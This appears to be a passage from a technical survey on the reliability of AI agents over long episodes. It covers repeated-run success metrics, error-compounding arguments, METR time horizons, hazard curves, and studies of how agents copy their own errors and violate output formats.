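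| Model | Single runs solved | Tasks solved at least once | Reported pass^20 | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 56.21% | 15.53% | 70 | 222 |

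GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on single runs but second on pass^20. Its single-run success rate is almost the same as Kimi-K3's, but its results depend mainly on the task. On about three quarters of the tasks, it either succeeded in every run or failed in every run. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 80% of tasks, so its success depends much more on the run. An operator could test GPT-6 Astra in advance and give it only the tasks it can do. Kimi-K3 would be more useful where someone can check the result and try again.

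The table also shows why averaging across tasks must come last. Raising Claude Opus 5's overall success rate to the twentieth power would give 0.03% instead of 47.53%, because this calculation treats all tasks as equally difficult.

Li and colleagues chose the estimator that raises each task's success rate to the twentieth power, because the unbiased one gives zero for any task with a failure in 20 runs. This makes most of the published figures higher than the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3's published figure is 17.6%, for example, but it solved only 13.4% of tasks every time. Claude Opus 5's published 47.53% matches 241 out of 507 tasks, so it seems to be a count of tasks solved every time. Using one estimator for all models would widen Claude Opus 5's narrow lead over GPT-6 Astra. Counting only tasks solved every time would also put Claude Opus 4.6 just ahead of Kimi-K3.

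Service errors also count as failed runs, and they affect pass^20 more than the single-run success rate. If outages ruined 0.5% of runs at random, about 10% of the tasks that an agent would otherwise always solve would fail at least once in 20 runs.

None of these figures is a rate of protocol violations. In an analysis of 79,853 failed runs, 85% had ended with the required end marker and no open question to the user. In most failures, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. The benchmark puts malformed calls in the same category.

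### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, first released in February 2026) proposes twelve metrics in four groups, with the groups borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The later conference version tests 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs of each task.

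| Group | What the metrics measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs are the same in repeated runs | Outcomes vary considerably for all models, and small models are often at least as consistent as large ones |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changes in data format or reworded instructions | Most models cope well with faults and new formats, but rewording still hurts many of them |
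| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success | Confidence has become more accurate overall, but on GAIA it is no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often agents break set rules, and how seriously | Recent models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds remain the most common violation |

The overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, so that good average behavior can't hide rare disasters. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

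The metric for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always fails gets the perfect score of 1, as does one that always succeeds. In five runs, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The score also depends on the number of runs, because an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.20 with five runs and 0.05 with twenty.

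The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is plausible, but it rests on two benchmarks with one harness each, and twenty-six tasks are very few for comparing models. The robustness result is more relevant to strict protocols because the changes included renamed parameters and new response formats, but it still measures task success rather than compliance.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

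Detecting a small difference between agents takes many episodes. Suppose 90% of one agent's episodes and 95% of another's get through turn 100 without breaking the protocol. A study would need about 430 episodes per agent, each on a different task, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Trials without failures don't help much to distinguish similar failure rates. Kaur calculates that after 520 such trials, the odds that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% are still 0.77 times what they were before.

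Running both agents on the same tasks usually makes a comparison more precise. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as solved if every run succeeds, and uses McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks on which two settings differ. Suppose one agent completes 60 of 100 tasks without a violation in any run, and another completes 70. If 12 tasks were free of violations only for the second agent and 2 only for the first, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. If the counts were 30 and 20, the figure would be about 20%, although the totals are the same.

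Gains and losses on individual tasks are useful in themselves. Milletarì and Kundu compare the open model Qwen3.8-27B with a version trained further on tasks similar to those in Thinkingbox. The average success rate rose by about nine points, and 291 tasks improved, but 126 got worse. Some of these changes are noise, since each model ran each task only 20 times. An operator who relies on one of those 126 tasks would still want to know about the decline before switching models.

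The harness may also matter more than the model. *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a LessWrong post, resamples a leaderboard of command-line agents by task and finds the top two statistically tied. Leading agents tend to be only a few points apart, and the choice of harness could change scores by much more. The leaderboard has no results for several agents in the same harness, so it can't fully separate the harness's effect from the model's.

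### What to hold fixed and publish

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the task, trial, software versions, budget, length reached, ending and harness configuration for every run. A comparison of protocol compliance should also publish the following items and keep the first five the same for all agents, unless one of them is the subject of the study:

- The checker, including its code, schema and settings.
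- The retry rule, with the number of attempts, when the count resets and what feedback the model receives.
- The turn limit and any limit on the length of a reply.
- The sampling settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, while Li and colleagues used 1.0 for most models, so their results for repeated runs are not directly comparable.
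- The history policy, meaning which of its earlier replies and errors the model still sees.
- The number of episodes that ended for each cause, by turn, along with the numbers of failed first attempts, failed retries, tasks and runs per task.

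## What per-turn accuracy predicts about long episodes

Benchmarks usually report accuracy for single replies and rarely a survival curve, so readers have to estimate performance over long episodes from that accuracy. The usual estimate is that if each reply passes with probability *p*, then *n* replies in a row all pass with probability *p*^*n*, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows.

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this calculation in a well-known argument against language models. These models are autoregressive, so each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on LeCun's keynote at MIT in July 2023, records the formula, and slides by LeCun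 (2024) give the reasoning. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a thread copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepts that training can reduce *e* but not that it can remove the problem. He still called these models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The formula needs three premises:

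1. The error rate is the same at every point.
2. Errors are independent, so an error at one point doesn't change the chance of an error at another.
3. There is no recovery, so a single error spoils the whole answer.

People who apply the formula to an agent's average accuracy add, usually without noticing, a fourth premise, that all episodes are equally difficult.

### From accuracy to horizon length

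With turns in place of tokens, the horizon length *H* at survival level *s* is the number of turns at which *p*^*H* = *s*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Sinha and colleagues state this as a proposition, rounded up to a whole number of steps.

| Per-turn accuracy | Horizon length at 50% | Horizon length at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 turns | 1 turn |
| 99% | 69 turns | 11 turns |
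| 99.5% | 139 turns | 22 turns |
| 99.9% | 693 turns | 106 turns |
| 99.99% | 6,932 turns | 1,054 turns |

For high accuracies, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Small mistakes in measuring accuracy therefore cause large mistakes in the horizon. If accuracy is 99%, give or take half a percentage point, the horizon could be anywhere from 46 to 139 turns.

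LeCun draws a pessimistic conclusion from the formula, because at any accuracy below 100% a long enough run will almost certainly fail. Sinha and colleagues are more optimistic, because a small gain in accuracy can lengthen the horizon greatly when accuracy is already high. Raising accuracy from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a turn to the 50% horizon, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon. For the horizon to double with every new model, accuracy would have to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. Progress on a single-step benchmark would appear to be slowing, even though the length of task the models could finish kept doubling.

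Both readings are correct about the formula. The pessimistic one describes what happens as *n* grows without limit, but real episodes end. At 99.99% accuracy, 97% of episodes would get through turn 300. The optimistic one assumes that developers can keep halving the error rate, but the formula doesn't show that an error rate of 0.1% is as easy to halve as one of 10%. Sinha and colleagues offer the proposition only as an illustration, since accuracy fell as episodes went on in their own experiments.

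### Changing error rates and related errors

The product of (1 − *h*(*t*)) from the Kaplan-Meier estimate holds whether or not errors are independent, because the hazard at each turn is already conditional on no earlier error. So *p*^*n* is exact whenever the hazard stays at 1 − *p*, and the premises matter only because the hazard could differ from 1 − *p* if they fail.

A changing error rate has little effect on the prediction if accuracy is measured over episodes as long as the ones being predicted. Suppose the hazard is 0.5% per turn for the first 50 turns and 1.5% for the next 50. Then 36.6% of episodes get through turn 100, the same to one decimal place as with a constant hazard of 1%. But a researcher who tested the same agent for only 50 turns would measure an accuracy of 99.5% and predict that 61% of episodes would get through turn 100.

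Independence is a much bigger assumption. If each turn has a 99% chance of passing and we don't know how the errors are related, survival at turn *n* can be anywhere from 1 − 0.01*n* (or zero, if that is negative) to 99%. At turn 10 the range is 90% to 99%, and assuming independence gives 90.4%. At turn 100 the range is 0% to 99%. Over short episodes, the multiplied figure is close to the worst case, so true survival can be noticeably higher but not noticeably lower. Over long episodes, accuracy alone puts almost no limit on survival, as the spread and clustered agents show.

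Related errors can also make the harness's stopping rule matter more. An agent might have a 1% chance of a violation at each turn while its record is clean, and a 20% chance at every turn after its first violation, perhaps because it copies its own mistakes. If the harness runs every episode for 100 turns, the pooled accuracy is 92%. Raising that to the 100th power predicts that one episode in 4,000 will be clean, but the true share is 37%. If the harness instead ends each run at the first violation, the agent never has a mistake to copy, so only its accuracy after a clean history matters.

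### Episodes of unequal difficulty

Suppose half of an agent's episodes are easy, with 99.9% accuracy per turn, and half are hard, with 98%. Within each episode, errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, so LeCun's premises all hold. The average accuracy per turn is 98.95%.

| Turn | Episodes that survive | Prediction from the average | Pooled hazard at this turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 1.05% |
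| 10 | 90% | 90% | 0.97% |
| 50 | 66% | 59% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 52% | 35% | 0.35% |
| 200 | 42% | 12% | 0.14% |

At turn 100, 90% of the easy episodes and 13% of the hard ones are still running, an average of 52%. The pooled hazard falls only because the hard episodes end first, as in the earlier example of fragile episodes. The 50% horizon is 112 turns, compared with a predicted 66.

For any mixture of constant accuracies, the error always goes in this direction, because the average of *p*^*n* is at least as large as the average accuracy raised to the power *n*. Estimating accuracy from runs that stop at the first violation can hide the error, but doesn't remove it. With a limit of 100 turns, this agent's estimated accuracy would be 99.3%, because the hard episodes contribute fewer turns. The prediction for turn 100 would then be 50%, which looks accurate, but the prediction for turn 200 would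 be 25%, while the true figure is 42%.

The results from *ToolTurns* and NCP-Bench deviated from the simple formula in the same direction, though neither study counts format violations.

### Protocols with and without repair

In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether the process might correct itself. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, considers this a reasonable rebuttal and notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats it as an empirical question whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in trained systems that work with a program that checks their output.

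A model can recover from errors in ordinary prose. After writing a wrong sum, it can write "that's wrong" and redo the calculation. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time. The formula, which treats every error as unrecoverable, would imply that only about seven tokens in a million are errors. More plausibly, the agent makes many more mistakes and repairs most of them.

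A strict format leaves less room for recovery. Once a model has put a stray comma before the closing brace of a JSON message, nothing it adds afterwards can make the message valid. If the harness then ends the run, the no-recovery premise is true by definition, so LeCun's argument fits strict protocols better than it fits the long answers he had in mind. But the claim that only a redesign can fix the problem is weakest here, because constrained decoding can block such a token. *e* is zero for the part of the protocol that a grammar covers, as long as the engine enforces the grammar correctly and the reply isn't cut off.

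If the protocol allows repair, only unrepaired violations compound, as with the retries discussed earlier. With an error rate of *e* and a probability *r* that the agent repairs a given error before it ends the run, the terminal hazard *e*(1 − *r*) replaces 1 − *p* in the horizon formula. An agent that makes an error on 1% of turns and repairs 90% of them has a 50% horizon of 693 turns, the same as an agent that has 99.9% accuracy and can't repair its errors. Taking a vote among several replies would also lower the terminal hazard. As long as a fixed share of errors is fatal, survival still falls exponentially, only more slowly. For survival to fall more slowly than exponentially, the terminal hazard would have to decrease as the episode goes on.

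Protocol violations should be easier to repair than mistakes in the work. If the warehouse agent asks to move 40 crates from a bay that holds 30, the harness rejects the request and the crates stay where they are. But if the agent asks to move 21 crates instead of 12, the harness moves them, and the agent has to notice the mistake unprompted and send nine back. A recovery rate measured on task mistakes may therefore underestimate how often agents recover from format violations.

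### Ord's half-life

The largest dataset used to test the compounding argument comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents software tasks, times skilled humans on the same tasks, and measures how the agents' success rate falls as the human completion time rises. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

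Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed explaining these results with a single number for each agent, a constant chance of failing per minute that the task would take a human. Under this model, the agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

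This is the same formula, ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), with minutes in place of turns, and it fixes the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close given the noise. METR had fitted a log-logistic curve, which has two free parameters. Ord's exponential curve has one, and he judged that it fits about as well, though he compared the curves by eye and called for a formal test.

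If the constant-hazard model was right, it suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that the agent must all get right, and that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans didn't fit the model. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded on more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord thought that humans might be better at correcting themselves. He also pointed out that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same slow decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

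### Weibull curves and declining hazards

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalyzed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter *k* to the exponential. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant. Above 1 it rises, as in a machine part that wears out, and below 1 it falls. For a median of *m*, the survival curve is

S(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*m*)^*k*)

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had lower hazards throughout, but about the same *k* as older ones. The table compares these shapes for a median of 100, in whatever unit the hazard is measured.

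| Length | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | *k* = 0.6, typical of AI agents | *k* = 0.37, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given median, a smaller *k* means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the median and a lower one on shorter tasks. Someone who knew only the median and assumed a constant hazard would therefore underestimate success on long tasks and overestimate it on short ones.

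Ord accepted the correction on February 4, 2026, and his original essay now has a note saying that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He changed his mind because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because an extra parameter always allows a fit at least as good.

The shape of the survival curve at high success rates remains very uncertain. If the 50% horizon is 100 minutes, a constant hazard puts the 99% horizon at about 87 seconds, and a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 puts it at about five seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull's. He leans toward the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but the data can't determine which curve is right. This uncertainty makes it risky to derive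 the 99% horizon for keeping to a protocol from the 50% one.

A *k* below 1 may only mean that METR's tasks are unequal, like the easy and hard episodes above, and not that agents become more reliable as they work. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, pointing out that every task could have a constant hazard without the combined curve showing it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides good evidence that the tasks are very unequal. It reports a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome of most of these tasks was nearly settled before the run began, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that faces the same small risk every minute.

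Measuring task length in human time could also produce a false decline in the hazard rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's standard curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and their curves predicted held-out results better. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In a hazard analysis, the flat stretch would look like a period in which agents hardly ever fail, but it may only reflect which tasks METR's designers happened to write.

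### Time horizons in late 2026 and what they measure

METR's time horizons have grown much longer since Ord's essay. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide partly because METR was running out of hard tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

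METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time in Ord's data was seven months. Models are still weak at judgment, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful.

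The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another.

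These results are strong evidence that language models can do long tasks, but much weaker evidence of how many turns an agent will keep to a protocol.

A time horizon is expressed in the time a human takes to do a task. METR describes it as a measure of the task's difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that the analysis ignores how long the AI takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so human hours can't be converted into turns at a fixed rate.

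The data also don't show when a run went wrong. The analysis uses only whether each run succeeded and how long its task takes people. A "hazard" at minute 60 therefore comes from comparing hour-long tasks with shorter ones, not from observing how often agents fail after an hour's worth of work. A protocol study can measure the violation rate at each turn, because its logs record the turn of every violation.

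The event is different as well, because METR's scoring programs judge the result of the work and not the form of the agent's messages.

METR also deliberately leaves out the kind of length that matters most for a protocol. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could divide them up and work in parallel. By this definition, an agent that processes 1,000 records in one conversation, each with a message in exactly the same format, has a short task, but the task is long for compliance because any message may break the format and each one adds to the history.

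Task success rates put an upper limit on the rate of terminal violations, because a run that succeeds can't have ended in a violation. If an agent succeeds on half of its runs, and every successful run takes at least 500 turns, then at least half of its runs got through turn 500 without a terminal violation. Its average terminal hazard over those turns is therefore at most 0.14% per turn. Evaluators would have to publish the number of turns along with the success rate for readers to calculate this limit for a real agent.

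## Finding out whether and why errors become more frequent

Task success rates don't show when an episode went wrong, so some studies score every step. They tend to find lower accuracy at late steps than at early ones. This doesn't prove that the hazard is rising, because accuracy at a late step is usually calculated from all episodes that reach it, including those that went wrong much earlier.

### Late-turn accuracy and the hazard

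The agent from the previous section has a 1% chance of a violation at each turn until its first violation, and a 20% chance at each turn after that. The harness lets every episode run for 100 turns.

| Turn | Episodes still clean before this turn | Accuracy over all episodes | Accuracy over clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 92% | 99% |
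| 100 | 37% | 87% | 99% |

Accuracy over all episodes falls by 12 points, although the hazard of a first violation stays constant. Accuracy falls even further if errors are permanent, so that every step after the first error also counts as wrong. Late-turn accuracy then equals the survival curve, which falls to 37% by turn 100 with a constant hazard of 1% per turn.

The pooled hazard can mislead in the other direction, because the episodes most prone to errors drop out first. If each episode has its own constant hazard, the pooled hazard can stay level or fall but never rise. A rising pooled hazard is therefore good evidence that later turns are riskier, but risk could also be increasing when the pooled hazard is flat. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* estimates a hazard directly, but most of the studies below report other measures.

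An error can also become visible later than it happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a language model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to their origins. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible failure was 67% of the run. A count of visible failures would therefore peak late even though most of the faults were early. A format check avoids this delay because it runs on every turn.

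### The running-sum experiments

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-sum task so that the model needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In the basic version, the model receives one word per turn, looks up its number, adds it to the total so far and replies with the new total inside a pair of tags. It may not write anything else, so it can't work through the sum in text. The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 episodes each.

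The study reports task accuracy, the share of episodes in which every total so far is correct, and turn accuracy, the share in which the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Task accuracy is a survival curve. Turn accuracy includes episodes with earlier mistakes, so it can fall without any rise in the hazard.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its episodes. That implies an average hazard of at least 4.5% per turn, so the hazard must have risen after the first turn. Part of the rise occurs because the total starts at zero, so the first turn requires only a look-up, while later turns also require an addition. The totals also tend to grow into the hundreds over a long episode, which makes the additions harder.

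Models were nearly perfect over long episodes when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add a given number to a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the number up. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up with the same Qwen3 models, reports that they could still keep a counter that goes up by 1 each turn in conditions where they failed to keep the running sum. Repetition alone doesn't seem to cause errors if each step is easy enough. Sending a short command in a fixed form is probably closer in difficulty to keeping the counter than to keeping the sum.

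To find out why turn accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, a drop since turn 1 must come from the longer context or the harder sums. If accuracy at turn 100 drops further as the share of wrong replies increases, the errors cause that further drop, because the length stays the same. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

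They found both effects, but larger models overcame only the first. With a correct history, accuracy at turn 100 improved steadily with size, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) had almost perfect accuracy. Accuracy fell even for these models when the history contained errors.

If a protocol ends the run at the first violation, only the results with a correct history matter. These results also come closest to a true hazard, because every episode reaches turn 100 with a clean record, even those that would normally have failed earlier, so dropout can't distort the comparison. On this task, 100 turns of context did little harm to the largest models tested. A compliance study could use this design to test the same late turn after clean histories of different lengths.

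Self-conditioning becomes important when the harness allows retries and keeps the failed attempts in the model's context. It is a good reason to delete malformed replies from the history, as SWE-agent does.

### Whether reasoning stops models from copying their errors

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where they reason at length before each reply, didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue a pattern, and that the models approach each turn afresh because the harness removes old reasoning from the history. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

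Later studies suggest that reasoning doesn't always protect a model from the effect of errors in its context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. The effect persisted when the models received outside feedback or correctly verified the earlier attempts. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on each problem with and without two of their own wrong answers in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved largely the same problems most reliably in both conditions (rank correlation 0.73). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, whose normal accuracy on a problem was therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy with the wrong answers present.

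The results may disagree because the tasks differ. In the running sum, every turn brings a new word and an old total is only a number, so earlier turns give the model much less to copy than a failed attempt at the problem it is now solving. Malformed messages are in between, because their content changes each turn but the required form stays the same. Injecting malformed replies instead of wrong totals would test this explanation.

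Sinha and colleagues also found some evidence in more realistic tasks. They manually reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker, since an agent may repeat a mistake because the same obstacle is still there. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code. Average performance was 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when a simulated user revealed it gradually. The models tended to guess early and then rely on their guesses. But the drop already appeared in conversations of two turns, so it doesn't show that errors become more frequent with length.

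Thinking also greatly increased how much work a model could do in one reply. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words whose values each model could sum in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. It was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could sum no more than six. All these models are from 2025 or earlier and well behind the current ones. The figures count steps within one turn, so GPT-5 had to get the format right only once in 2,176 steps.

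### Format failures in the running-sum task

The study's task also requires a strict answer format, and an appendix reports how often models broke it. A reply fails if the answer tags are missing or contain anything other than a whole number, so a wrong total in the correct format is not a protocol violation. Sinha and colleagues put the fraction of format failures at around 0.1 and conclude that these failures were not the main cause of errors.

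In the text, they define that fraction as a share of all samples, but in a figure caption they define it as a share of errors. For a strict protocol, the two definitions give very different horizons. If failures were independent and 10% of replies at every turn were malformed, the 50% horizon would be seven turns. If instead 5% of replies contained an error and only a tenth of those were malformed, it would be 139 turns.

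The failures had identifiable causes. Qwen3-8B often did its working inside the tags, writing `39 + 51 = 90` where only `90` was allowed. With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models could do their working outside the tags, and their format errors became negligible. In a version with ten words per turn, Gemma3-12B's failure fraction jumped to 1.0 when its context window filled up. That is a real increase in the hazard, but a designer can predict the turn at which it will happen and prevent it.

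Models also copied the form of their own replies. If their earlier replies contained only answers, they stopped reasoning after a few turns, even though the prompt still included the instruction to think step by step. Under a strict protocol, this tendency could help, because a history of valid messages gives the model many examples to copy.

### Mittal's geometric curves and rising hazard

Mittal (2026) claims explicitly in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that the hazard rises during a run. The study analyzes 10,664 runs by nine models, mostly from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Three of its four tasks give the model a series of operations: updating account balances, tracking a variable among distractions, and editing a string. In the fourth, ToolQA, the agent calls a tool to find each next link in a hidden chain. A program checks whether the final answer is right.

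For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared three possible curves for the decline in success as the number of steps increased. The geometric curve *r*^*H*, where *r* is the reliability per step and *H* the number of steps, fit best for 28 combinations. A constant hazard would produce this curve, but Mittal argues that the hazard rises, citing a fall in average accuracy per step from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

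That is late-turn accuracy, and Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered from an error. If errors are permanent, accuracy falls even when the hazard is constant, so the observed decline is not evidence of a rising hazard. In identical runs of 16 steps, a constant hazard that gave an accuracy of 0.58 over the first five steps would give only about 0.07 over the last five. The observed decline is much smaller, probably because the average combines models and tasks with very different error rates.

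The ToolQA results support the claim better:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of eight-step chains. If a 16-step chain is like two of these in a row, a constant hazard would give a success rate of 76% (0.87²). The model got 13%, which suggests that the later steps were much riskier. The evidence is thin, because the percentages are consistent with only about 15 runs each. Qwen2.5-7B also did better on 16 steps than on four, which should happen only by chance if longer chains just add opportunities to fail.

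Mittal's projections for longer tasks don't follow from the stated formula. From an average per-step reliability of 0.61, Mittal projects success rates of 0.42 at 8 steps, 0.36 at 15, 0.33 at 20, 0.30 at 30 and 0.24 at 100. But 0.61^8 is about 0.02. No single per-step reliability can produce all these figures, since 0.42 at 8 steps requires 0.90 and 0.24 at 100 steps requires 0.986.

They would make sense if Mittal had calculated *r*^*H* separately for each model and task and then averaged the results. Suppose that reliability is 0.998 for 30% of the combinations of model and task, 0.93 for 20% and 0.25 for the other half. The average is 0.61, and the projected success rates are 0.41, 0.36, 0.34, 0.31 and 0.25, each within about a point of Mittal's. The 0.24 at 100 steps would then be an average over some combinations that usually succeed and others that almost never do, so it would be a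 poor forecast for any particular agent.

In 21% of runs, the harness couldn't parse at least one turn as a valid action, which is the closest result to a measure of protocol compliance. This share rose with the number of steps, but it would do so even if the violation rate per turn were constant, because longer runs have more turns that can fail. A constant rate of 1.5% per turn would produce 21% in runs of 16 turns. The true rate for models of this kind may be higher, since Mittal excluded three small models for failing to keep to the response format.

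### Success rates on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, for 23,392 episodes in total. They measured success as finishing the task, and length as the estimated time a person would need. With their standard harness, average success was 76.3% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes), 59.8% on medium ones (5 to 30 minutes), 50.5% on long ones (30 to 120 minutes) and 52.1% on very long ones.

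Their test treats a long task as four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so a geometric decline predicts 33% on long tasks, and the actual figure was 22.2%. Of the other nine models, only GLM-4.5 Air also fell below its prediction, and eight did better than predicted. On average, success declined more slowly than the geometric curve. The models averaged 76.3% on short tasks, which predicts 34% on long tasks when raised to the fourth power, but the observed average was 50.5%. Making a prediction for each model and then averaging is fairer, but still gives only 46%.

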